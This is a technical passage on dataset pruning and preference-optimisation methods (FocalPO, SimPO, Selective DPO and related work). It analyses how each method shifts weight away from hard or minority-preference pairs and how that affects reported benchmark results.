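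Pruning by GraNd or EL2N does serious damage when it removes more of the data. With 30% of the data left, GraNd's worst-class accuracy was half that of random deletion, and its average accuracy was nearly 19 points lower. In one comparison in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), deleting a tenth of the images by EL2N gave an accuracy of 73.3%, slightly better than random deletion, but deleting half gave 37.6%, against 65.4% for random deletion.

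It seems hard to find a score that prunes all classes equally. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues found that every score they tried on ImageNet left the classes unbalanced, whether they deleted the easy images or the hard ones. They had to keep at least half as many images in each class as an equal cut would have left. Part of the problem may be that the preliminary model has already trained on the images it scores. *UNSEEN* (2025) instead used models that had not seen the images. The resulting scores favoured hard classes, and accuracy stayed more even across classes as pruning increased.

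### A two-class example

GraNd and Forgetting keep more of the hard classes but seldom improve on the full dataset's worst-class accuracy. Vysogorets and colleagues explain why with an example in which each image is a single number. Numbers in the easy class centre on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Those in the hard class centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. A classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns every number above it to the hard class. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the error rates are

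easy-class error = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

hard-class error = Φ(t − 1)

Average error is lowest at a threshold of t = −0.17, where the classifier misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. Lowering the threshold to −0.33 makes both error rates 9.1%. Moving it in either direction from there raises the error of one class, so no other threshold has a lower worst-class error. The average error rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

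Ordinary training minimises average error, so developers have to change the mix of data to reach the lower threshold. Vysogorets and colleagues prove that class sizes should be proportional to the classes' standard deviations, which here means two hard examples for each easy one. If developers started with 200 of each and kept half the data, they would have about 67 easy examples and 133 hard ones, chosen at random within each class.

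Suppose they instead delete every example within a certain distance of its class's centre, as some pruning methods do. The easy class is more tightly packed, so it loses more examples, and the mix shifts toward the hard class, as intended. But the best threshold stays at −0.17 as long as the deleted zones don't reach it, because all the examples near it remain and moving it would cause exactly as many new mistakes as before. Random deletion with the same class totals also removes some of the easy examples near the threshold, so the threshold moves and the hard class benefits.

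### Quotas for hard classes

Photographs have no single standard deviation to measure, so the repair uses each class's error rate instead:

share of a class to keep = share of the dataset to keep × (class's error rate / average error rate)

Suppose two classes are the same size, and the preliminary model is 90% accurate on one and 60% accurate on the other. Their error rates are 10% and 40%, which average 25%. To keep half the dataset, developers keep 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, they keep all of it and divide the excess among the other classes.

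Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised worst-class accuracy to 45.3%, almost ten points higher than training on the full dataset. Average accuracy fell by about six points, compared with five for random halving. Training on all the data with extra weight on hard classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. The images within each class had to be chosen at random, as the two-class example would suggest. When Vysogorets and colleagues combined the same quotas with GraNd's choice of images, worst-class accuracy at half the data was 30.1%, slightly lower than with GraNd alone.

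A later test of quotas, in *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026), was less favourable. It used a stronger network, which had a worst-class accuracy of 55% when trained on all of CIFAR-100. With quotas, the figure was 54% on half the data and 11% on a tenth. On ImageNet, quotas and the other methods that fixed their selection in advance had a worst-class accuracy of zero at every level of pruning. Hassan and colleagues' own method, which changes the quotas during training and makes a new selection for every pass, kept 48% on CIFAR-100 while using a tenth of the data at a time. An image left out of one pass can return in a later one.

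These quotas, like those for COMPAS, work only for groups that someone has identified, and a neglected group may lie within a class. In Waterbirds, a set of land bird and waterbird pictures, 95% of the training images of waterbirds have water in the background. A model can therefore do well by relying on the background, but it then misclassifies waterbirds on land. Quotas for the four combinations of bird and background improved accuracy on the combination with the lowest accuracy.

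Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied ten datasets of this kind without using group labels to choose the data. EL2N picked out many examples from the unusual groups, so keeping the hardest examples could make a dataset more balanced. But a more balanced dataset didn't reliably improve the model's performance on its worst group. When the groups are known, researchers can design pruning around them. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, did this with three text datasets and improved several measures of fairness.

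### Why rare examples can be worth memorising

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that odd examples aren't safe to delete just because a network has to memorise them and seems to learn nothing general from them. On his definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably would not have without it.

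His argument concerns long-tailed data, where many kinds of thing are individually rare but common together. Suppose 1,000 rare kinds of bird each account for one in 10,000 photographs. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, about 368 of those kinds will appear exactly once. If nothing else in the collection resembles them, the model can recognise them later only by memorising the single example of each. These 368 kinds make up about 3.7% of future photographs, so deleting their examples could lower accuracy by that much. One example is not enough to determine whether its kind will appear again or was a fluke, but in long-tailed data enough of these kinds reappear that memorising their examples improves accuracy.

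*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory describes typical datasets. The theory also doesn't provide a way to choose which examples to keep. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that training on a useful rare example can affect the model's prediction for that example as strongly as training on a mislabelled one affects its prediction for the mislabelled one. The difference is that the useful example also helps the model with other examples.

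### From classes to preferences

Feldman's argument applies well to rare questions, such as the one about a funeral rite, where a single informed label is like the only photograph of a rare bird in an image dataset.

The results from pruning image datasets carry over less well to contested questions, because the classes in these experiments have agreed labels. Deleting 400 of 500 photographs of oranges doesn't change the correct label for the remaining 100. With preferences, the model should also learn how many people hold each view, and pruning changes those proportions in the data.

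In the question about lending to a brother, the model predicts A with probability 0.7. Each of the 70 choices of A has an EL2N score of 0.42, and each of the 30 choices of B has a score of 0.99. Keeping the highest-scoring half leaves all 30 choices of B and only 20 of A, so the minority becomes a 60% majority. Trimmed loss would have deleted the minority from the same data. Dynamic Uncertainty would give both sides the same score, because the probability of B is always 1 minus the probability of A and the two vary by the same amount. It might drop the whole question once the prediction settles. When developers prune preference pairs, as some now do, what happens to a minority therefore depends heavily on the score they choose.

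Equalizing accuracy also raises the average error far more when people disagree about the same prompt. In the two-class example, the increase was 0.6 points. In the lending case, a model that always recommends A is wrong for the 30% of annotators who prefer the other answer. To be wrong equally often for both sides, it would have to recommend each answer half the time, which would raise the average error from 30% to 50%.

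## FocalPO: giving less weight to preferences the model ranks wrongly

DPO gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly but, according to earlier research, seldom corrects them. FocalPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore gives these pairs less weight. It keeps every pair in the data, but a minority preference can still lose influence. How much it loses depends on one setting, γ.

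### How rarely DPO reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues trained three openly available models of increasing size, GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, on the HH-RLHF dataset, using three random seeds for each. For 1,000 of the training pairs, they tracked whether the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is roughly when a developer would stop training. The training loss kept falling, mostly because the model widened the gap between the two answers in pairs it already ranked correctly.

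They also worked out how low the loss on a pair has to go before the order changes. Let c be ln(π₀(rejected)/π₀(chosen)), which is positive if the reference model favours the rejected answer. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if

loss ≤ −ln σ(βc)

If the reference model makes the rejected answer 22,000 times likelier, c is 10, and with β at 0.1 the loss has to fall from 0.693 at the start to 0.313 to correct the ranking. If c is 50, it has to fall to 0.007. Long answers can easily produce large values of c, and the hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the easy pairs generally had less ambiguous labels, so some of the pairs that DPO failed to correct may have been contested.

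FocalPO defines a misranked pair differently, by comparing the two answers' implied scores, which are relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model made the rejected answer 10,000 times likelier than the preferred one, and training has cut this to 100 times. Chen and colleagues would still count the pair as misranked, since the model would almost always give the rejected answer. FocalPO treats it as correctly ranked because the odds have moved 100-fold toward the preferred answer. With β at 0.1, the recorded choice has an implied probability of σ(0.1 × ln 100) = 0.61. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this property of DPO as a target margin equal to the reference model's gap between the two answers. When the reference model favours the rejected answer, the target is negative, so a model can meet it without reversing the order.

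In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the gap in implied scores generally kept growing even on pairs that stayed in the wrong order. FocalPO would therefore not reduce the weight of many pairs that DPO failed to correct. It reduces the weight of pairs where training has moved the model against the recorded choice, as happens with the minority's choices on a contested question.

### The weight on each pair

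Liu and colleagues multiply the DPO loss by a power of p, the probability the model gives to the recorded choice:

FocalPO loss = −p^γ ln p

At γ = 0 this is the ordinary DPO loss. The idea comes from focal loss, an image recognition method that multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^γ to concentrate training on hard examples. Liu and colleagues wanted the reverse and first tried (1 − p)^(−γ), but training often broke down, so they used p^γ as an approximation. But (1 − p)^(−γ) raises the weight of easy pairs and leaves badly misranked ones almost unchanged, while p^γ mainly lowers the weight of misranked pairs.

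To find how strongly a pair influences training, let z be the gap between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so that p = σ(z). A small increase in z raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and the product rule gives

weight = −d(loss)/dz = p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ ln p)

The middle factor, 1 − p, is DPO's weight. The other two get smaller as p falls.

| Probability of the recorded choice | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | FocalPO, γ = 0.5 |
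|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | −0.13 |

The weight is a bell-shaped function of z. It is low for pairs the model already predicts well, rises as the prediction gets worse, and falls again for pairs the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05 in their experiments. They describe the weight as highest where the gap is close to zero, and say that it shifts the focus to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

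By the formula, though, FocalPO with γ = 0.05 still concentrates on the model's errors, only somewhat less than DPO does. The weight peaks at a probability of about 0.10, where the model is fairly confident in the wrong answer. A pair with probability 0.1 has about seven times the weight of one with probability 0.9, compared with nine times under DPO. A misranked pair gets less weight than an undecided one only if its probability is below about 0.001.

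At γ = 0.5, a pair's weight turns negative when the model assigns the recorded preference a probability below 0.135. Training on the pair then pushes the model away from the recorded choice, so if the annotator chose B, the model becomes more confident in A.

### What happens to a 70/30 split

For the question about lending to a brother, the prediction settles where the two sides' total weights balance. If p is now the predicted probability of A, that means

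70 × weight(p) = 30 × weight(1 − p)

Under DPO, the balance point is 0.70, the annotators' actual split. It moves to 0.72 at γ = 0.05, to 0.82 at γ = 0.2 and to 0.92 at γ = 0.25. Slightly above 0.25, the balance point disappears, and the prediction for A keeps climbing toward 1 as training continues. At γ = 0.5, for example, when the model predicts A with probability 0.7, each choice of A has a weight of 0.21 and each choice of B has 0.15, so the majority has more weight per person as well as more people. The final result is the same as if a developer had deleted all 30 choices of B.

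The published setting is therefore mild, but a stronger one could erase the minority preference. Even at γ = 0.05, smaller minorities lose proportionally more, with the model representing a 10% minority as 7.9% and a 1% minority as 0.58%.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that FocalPO makes the predicted preferences smoother and the model less overconfident when it is wrong. But on a contested question, FocalPO makes the prediction more lopsided than the annotators' choices. If the 30 choices of B were mistakes, this is a small improvement.

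The change would be hard to see in the trained model's answers because DPO already shifts the odds 4,800-fold toward A when β is 0.1. FocalPO at γ = 0.05 would shift them about 12,500-fold.

### The margin in SimPO

SimPO, another variant of DPO, can distort the split more than FocalPO's published setting does. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and scored each answer by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by β. They also require the preferred answer to win by a target margin, m:

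SimPO loss = −ln σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

They recommend a margin m between 0.5 and 1.5. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the weight on a pair is proportional to σ(m − gap). Raising m from 0 to 1 increases the weight of a pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 2 from 0.12 to 0.27, and the weight of a pair that it misranks by 2 from 0.88 to 0.95. Every pair gains weight, but the misranked pair now has 3.5 times the weight of the correctly ranked one, down from 7.4 times. Liu and colleagues noticed this relative shift and presented FocalPO as a way to make it explicit.

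In the lending example, the margin makes the choices of A keep widening the gap even after the model has learned to prefer A. When m is 1, the gap settles at 1.43 instead of 0.847, which corresponds to a preference of 81% under the Bradley–Terry model. Across the recommended range, the preference is between 75% and 86%, compared with 72% for FocalPO at γ = 0.05. SimPO uses the margin to get better answers and does not mention minorities or noisy labels as a reason for it. Removing the margin lowered Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for chat models, from 21.5% to 16.8%. The drop was much smaller, from 32.1% to 30.9%, for a version of Mistral that had already been trained to follow instructions.

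Predicting more of the recorded choices correctly doesn't guarantee better answers. As Meng and colleagues raised the margin, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues saw something similar during DPO training, where ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first and then moved in opposite directions.

### Results with AI labels and AI judges

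Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B with γ fixed at 0.05 and tested both on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and for each one GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts that are harder, and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The table gives win rates in percent, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.

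| Method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 33.8 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| FocalPO | 54.7 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

FocalPO came first in every column, but only its 6.5-point lead over DPO with Llama is large. The standard error of a win rate on 805 prompts can be as high as 1.8 points, so a one-point lead over SimPO could easily be chance. Tuning can also matter more than the choice of loss. Mistral-7B trained with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset scored 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2 in Meng and colleagues' experiment and 20.6% in the FocalPO experiment.

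On grade-school maths, FocalPO scored lower than DPO with Llama (72.6% against 75.4%) and slightly higher with Mistral (33.0% against 31.8%). When the model disagrees with a preference label in maths, the label could well be correct and reflect an error the model missed, so lower scores with both models would have been a warning sign.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, using the original focal loss to stress misranked pairs. It did worse than DPO on the benchmark, while FocalPO did better, which they take as support for concentrating on correctly ranked pairs. But they used γ = 1 to stress misranked pairs and only γ = 0.05 to reduce their weight. Under DPO, a pair with probability 0.1 gets 9 times the weight of one with probability 0.9. FocalPO lowered that ratio to about 7, whereas the opposite version raised it to about 52. The comparison therefore shows that a very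 strong emphasis on errors does harm, but not what a mild one would do, or whether strongly reducing the weight of misranked pairs would also have done harm.

On the lending question, the version that gives more weight to errors would settle at 62% for A, which overstates the minority. Someone judging it only by how well it reproduced the annotators' split would also find it worse than DPO, but for a different reason.

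The preference labels in these experiments came from AI models rather than people. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback, the training data for Mistral, and a reward model called ArmoRM judged those used to train Llama. A reward model gives a pair the same label every time, so its labels never split 70/30 on a pair. When the trained Llama model misranks a pair, its ranking differs from ArmoRM's, perhaps because the pattern is hard to learn or because ArmoRM's label is wrong.

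The judges were AI models too. To illustrate the improvement, Liu and colleagues asked how long it would take to walk around the world. The DPO model answered about 335 days, assuming the walker never stops. The FocalPO model allowed eight hours of walking a day and answered 1,002 days. Liu and colleagues preferred this answer partly because it was closer to GPT-4 Turbo's answer of 1,169. It is more sensible, but benchmarks of this kind reward agreement with an AI judge. If FocalPO had made a model worse at representing a human minority, neither the training labels nor the tests would have shown it.

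### Should misranked pairs get more weight or less?

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a reason to give less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. DPO updates most strongly where the model disagrees with the label, and a reasonably good model tends to disagree with wrong labels, so the strongest updates come from the labels most likely to be wrong. Once a model has overfitted, DPO can also make its strongest updates on pairs where people are almost evenly split.

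Their method gives less weight to answers that several reward models score inconsistently, which is a different signal from the trained model's own error. It did better than DPO when they trained GPT-2 Medium on human comparisons. On the lending question, reward models with enough data should all predict about 0.7, so their scores would differ little and the minority's choices would probably keep most of their weight.

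A misranked pair can also be correctly labeled and come from a comparison that is rare in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a model too simple to give them arbitrary probabilities. The best answer appeared in only 10 of 60 comparisons, and the other 50 were between the two worse answers. DPO gave the best answer the lowest probability of the three. When the data had ten comparisons of each pair, DPO ranked it first. The ten comparisons that included the best answer were the ones needed to correct the model, and FocalPO would have given less weight to any of them that the model misranked. The same could happen to the few labels on an unusual funeral rite.

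In *DynamicFocalPO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) start by emphasizing correctly ranked pairs and gradually bring in harder ones, as in curriculum learning. They report better results than DPO and FocalPO with the same two models and benchmarks. If the extra factor fades out completely by the end of training, the prediction for the lending question should return to 0.70. If it only weakens, some of the shift toward the majority will remain.

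*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026) gives misranked pairs more weight. It replaces SimPO's fixed margin with a separate one for each pair. The margin is zero when the pair's gap is at or above the average for the current training batch, and it increases as the gap falls further below that average. On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO's length-controlled win rate was 24.3% for Mistral-7B, against 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it was 46.1%, against 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO.

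Deng and colleagues' tests of the separate components gave less clear results. When they also gave correctly ranked pairs a margin, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose to 48.6%, but that of a Llama model without the earlier instruction training fell from 26.3% to 22.3%. They did not compare their method with FocalPO. FocalPO improved on DPO by giving misranked pairs less weight, while their method did so by giving them more, so a better AlpacaEval score is weak evidence of whether those pairs are mostly mistakes.

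*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) tested this more directly by reversing some labels at random and checking which pairs its method gave less weight. With a language model, at most half of the pairs the method flagged had reversed labels. The paper also proves a limit on what anyone can infer from one label per pair. On a 70/30 question, even someone who knew the true scores and assumed a 50% chance of reversal would be wrong 30% of the time about whether the label had been reversed.

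## Selective DPO: leaving out the hardest half of the data

FocalPO keeps every preference pair but gives some less weight. Selective DPO, from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), deletes the pairs with the highest loss before the main training run. Models trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback did much better on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on all of it. Gao and colleagues argue that the deleted pairs were mostly too hard for the model rather than wrong. But a high loss can also come from an unpopular opinion, and nobody seems to have checked whose preferences the method would delete from human-labeled data.

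### Ranking pairs by held-out loss

A model can have a low loss on a preference pair just because it memorised that pair in training. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues split the dataset into two random halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and use it to score the other half. They do this three times with different splits, which produces six scoring models. They call these reference models, but they are separate from the reference model in the DPO formula. A pair's difficulty is its average loss under the three models that were not trained on it. They then keep the easiest 50% of pairs and train the original model on them with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

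For the question about lending to a brother, each scoring model would train on about 35 choices of A and 15 of B. If it fits them well, it predicts A with a probability near 0.7, so the choices of B again have the higher loss, about 1.20. As long as the scoring models rank more than half of all pairs correctly, the median loss is below 0.693. Keeping only the easiest half therefore removes every pair with an average loss above 0.693, including all 30 choices of B.

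Labels on rare questions may be even more likely to be left out. If the dataset has only one informed label about the funeral rite, no model that scores it has trained on anything similar. Feldman argued that a model can learn such an example only by memorising it, and held-out scoring is designed to exclude memorisation. The label will therefore have a high loss unless the model can guess it from examples about other subjects.

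Gao and colleagues also tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten subsets of the data and tracked 300 held-out pairs. For each pair, they recorded the step after which the gap in implied scores stayed above 0.4, a probability of at least 0.6 for the recorded choice. Models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run, and a pair's average step correlated strongly with its average held-out loss (about 0.93).

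So a pair's difficulty persists across training runs. But misclicks and minority choices would be consistently difficult too. When a model predicts A with probability 0.7, the gap for a choice of B is −0.847, which stays below 0.4 however often one repeats the training.

### Higher win rates and longer answers

The table gives win rates in percent after training on UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues took the DPO and Mistral SimPO results from the SimPO paper and reran SimPO for Llama.

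| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 20.8 | 21.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 20.3 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO's gains over DPO are far too large to be chance. They may be slightly overstated on AlpacaEval 2, because Gao and colleagues chose to keep the easiest 50% of the data after testing on the same 805 prompts with a different judge. Selective DPO leads SimPO on Arena-Hard by only a fraction of a point.

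Part of the gain comes from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. Controlling for length reduces the improvement over DPO from 16.4 points to 12.0 for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues suspect a bias in the data, but the pairs they deleted tended to have somewhat longer answers than those they kept, so the cause isn't obvious. Annotators disagree about how long an answer should be, so some would consider longer answers a loss.

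When Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the AlpacaEval 2 test with GPT-4.1 as the judge in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, most of the benefit disappeared after controlling for length. With Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. With Mistral-7B, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. It rose slightly in two other settings, from 2.4% to 3.1% with Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 3.6% when Llama-3-8B trained on a smaller dataset. With a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, Selective DPO had a raw win rate of 1.1%, against 20.3% for DPO, which suggests that training failed. Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune Selective DPO carefully. Still, their results make the improvement in quality look less certain than the increase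 in length.

### What the hard pairs contain

In their appendices, Gao and colleagues looked for simpler signs of difficulty. Hard pairs tended to have longer answers, and the reward model ArmoRM tended to score the rejected answer higher. But easy and hard pairs overlapped so much on these measures and on GPT-4's ratings that none predicted difficulty well.

The paper also shows nine pairs from a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, ranked by how difficult they are for Mistral-7B. In the three easiest, the rejected answer sounds like an excited child, with giggling and bouncing, while the preferred answer is plain. The next three come from around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where adding more pairs starts to make the model worse. Their labels are correct, but the tasks take skill, such as adding 62,944,725 to a fifteen-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino.

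Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as probably mislabelled, unusual in style, or conceptually complex. In one such pair, the user asks for punctuation, and the preferred answer adds a long, unrequested travel description. In another, the user asks the model to pick one of three options. The preferred answer is in a childish voice, and the rejected answer is "Yes."

This last label is probably a mistake, since the user wanted one of the options. But its high loss may come mostly from the childish style. If annotators rejected it in most of the dataset's pairs, a label that favors it will be hard to predict, whether the annotator misclicked or enjoys playful answers.

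Deleting hard pairs also removed useful ones. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of many pairs that taught maths, and to the model often giving the right answer in a conversational style instead of the format the test requires. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 6.1 points for Llama, 2.4 for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma. The useful pairs that were deleted seem to have been like the tax question, with correct labels that the model had yet to learn from, and the AlpacaEval results did not reveal their loss.

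### Are the hard pairs mistakes?

Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. If those labels were mostly wrong, reversing them should have helped, but training on the reversed pairs still made the model worse.

This is weak evidence, because reversing a whole set of labels helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. They also ran the test on the Argilla dataset, which they describe as high-quality, although hard pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors. A more targeted test on UltraFeedback reversed only the labels that ArmoRM identified as mistakes, and raised the raw win rate from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama. So at least the mistakes that ArmoRM could recognise don't explain much of the gain from deleting hard pairs.

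The paper's explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, from easy pairs to hard ones. By their estimate, the 3-billion-parameter model peaked after 64% of the data, the 7-billion one after 71%, and the 14-billion one after 81%. Difficulty rankings also carried over only partly between sizes. Ranking the pairs with a 3-billion-parameter model helped a 7-billion one somewhat, but slightly less than the larger model's own ranking did.

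Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report results in *Less is More* that are hard to reconcile with this explanation. They measured each pair's margin, the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, using the scores implied by a small DPO-trained model. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B separately on 2,000 pairs with the most negative margins, 2,000 with the most positive, and 2,000 near zero. The loss fell as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, so the model had no trouble learning the negative pairs. It learned the pairs near zero poorly.

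Training on the negative pairs taught the model the opposite of what the test rewarded. On the human-labeled HH-RLHF dataset, GPT-4 gave the model trained on the most negative pairs a 32% win rate, compared with 84% for one trained on random pairs.

That doesn't show the negative labels were mistakes either. Pairs selected because they contradict a model will all favor the responses it ranks lower, whatever the annotators' reasons. The 30 choices of B contradict a model that prefers A, but a model trained on those 30 alone would easily learn to prefer B.

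### Would a larger model recover the dropped preferences?

A larger model might recover the examples that need skill. A 14-billion-parameter model may be able to learn the arithmetic or the tax rule that a 3-billion-parameter one can't, and the increase from 64% to 81% is consistent with this. But even a perfect model can't lower its loss on both sides of a contested question.

So as models grow, the pairs that need skill should become easier, while misclicks and minority choices stay hard. A developer with a larger model might delete fewer pairs, but a larger share of the deleted pairs would be sincere minority choices. No experiment has tested this. Gao and colleagues used labels from AI models, so their results can't show how model size interacts with human disagreement.

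More data has a similar limit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained models on comparisons generated from known scores. The models often misordered answers with similar scores when data were scarce, but less often as the data grew. If people split 51/49 between two answers, though, the order counted as correct is the majority's. More comparisons make that narrow majority easier to detect, but they don't help the model reflect what the other 49% prefer.

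### Does the order matter, or only what is left out?

Selective DPO trains on pairs from easy to hard, as in curriculum learning, and leaves out the hardest ones. Gao and colleagues tested these two steps separately by comparing training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easy pairs in random order.

When a model trained on all the pairs in order from easy to hard, it improved at first and then got worse once it reached the hard ones. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. Training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average across four models, with ArmoRM as the judge.

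Training on the hardest pairs last could itself cause harm. On the lending question, a sorted run would train on all the choices of A first and then on the choices of B. The prediction for A would rise well above 0.7 and then fall, and its final value would depend on the learning rate. Gao and colleagues checked for such problems by mixing random pairs into every batch and by changing the learning rate, but neither prevented the decline.

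Evidence on ordering alone is mixed. In their review, Kim and Lee (2024) found no clear benefit from sorting preference data by prompt length or attention scores. Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) found a benefit, but their method, CurriDPO, also used several pairs per prompt and updated the reference model during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, later compared CurriDPO with ordinary training on the full dataset. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting model 75% of the time with CurriDPO and 78% with ordinary training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 62% and 64%.

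Pang and colleagues, however, found that DPO worked better when they sorted pairs by the gap between the two answers' AI ratings, starting with the largest. CurriDPO can use similar ratings, so the choice of score doesn't fully explain the different results. Ordering seems to help in some training set-ups and not others, and it isn't yet clear which.

Pang and colleagues also used the hard pairs in a method called MixDPO. It applies DPO to most of the data, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the roughly 7,400 pairs with the smallest rating gaps, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. MixDPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%, but it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. Using supervised fine-tuning on half the dataset cut the length-controlled rate to 3.8%.

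Imitation could preserve a minority preference better than DPO does. A model that best fits 70 examples of A and 30 of B writes A 70% of the time, without the 4,800-fold shift in the odds. In practice the model might still favour A too much, since Liu, Xu and their co-authors found that supervised fine-tuning also amplifies majority opinions.

### Other rules for choosing pairs

Many developers now select preference pairs by margin, but they disagree about which margins to keep. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes the simplest rule, which removes any pair in which a reward model scores the rejected answer at least as high as the preferred one. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep pairs with large and consistent margins.

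Deng, Zhong and colleagues combine margins from a reward model and a DPO-trained model, and favour pairs where both are large. Training on 10% of UltraFeedback, selected this way, worked better than training on all of it. Results varied more on datasets with human labels. With 2,000 selected pairs from a dataset of Reddit summaries, the win rate was 83%, compared with 37% for the full dataset. On HH-RLHF, it was 90% with the selected pairs and 92% with the full dataset.

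Requiring a large margin from both models gives some protection against one model's errors, but it does little to protect a minority's preferences. If both models have learned the 70/30 split, each gives a choice of B a margin of −0.847, so the minority's choices would rank as the least valuable under both.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, do the reverse and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, starting with the most negative. They argue that models learn the most from these pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, their models roughly matched or beat models trained on the full data, including when the training data came from SHP, a dataset of human preferences. But when they trained a reward model on a tenth of another dataset, Skywork, its accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

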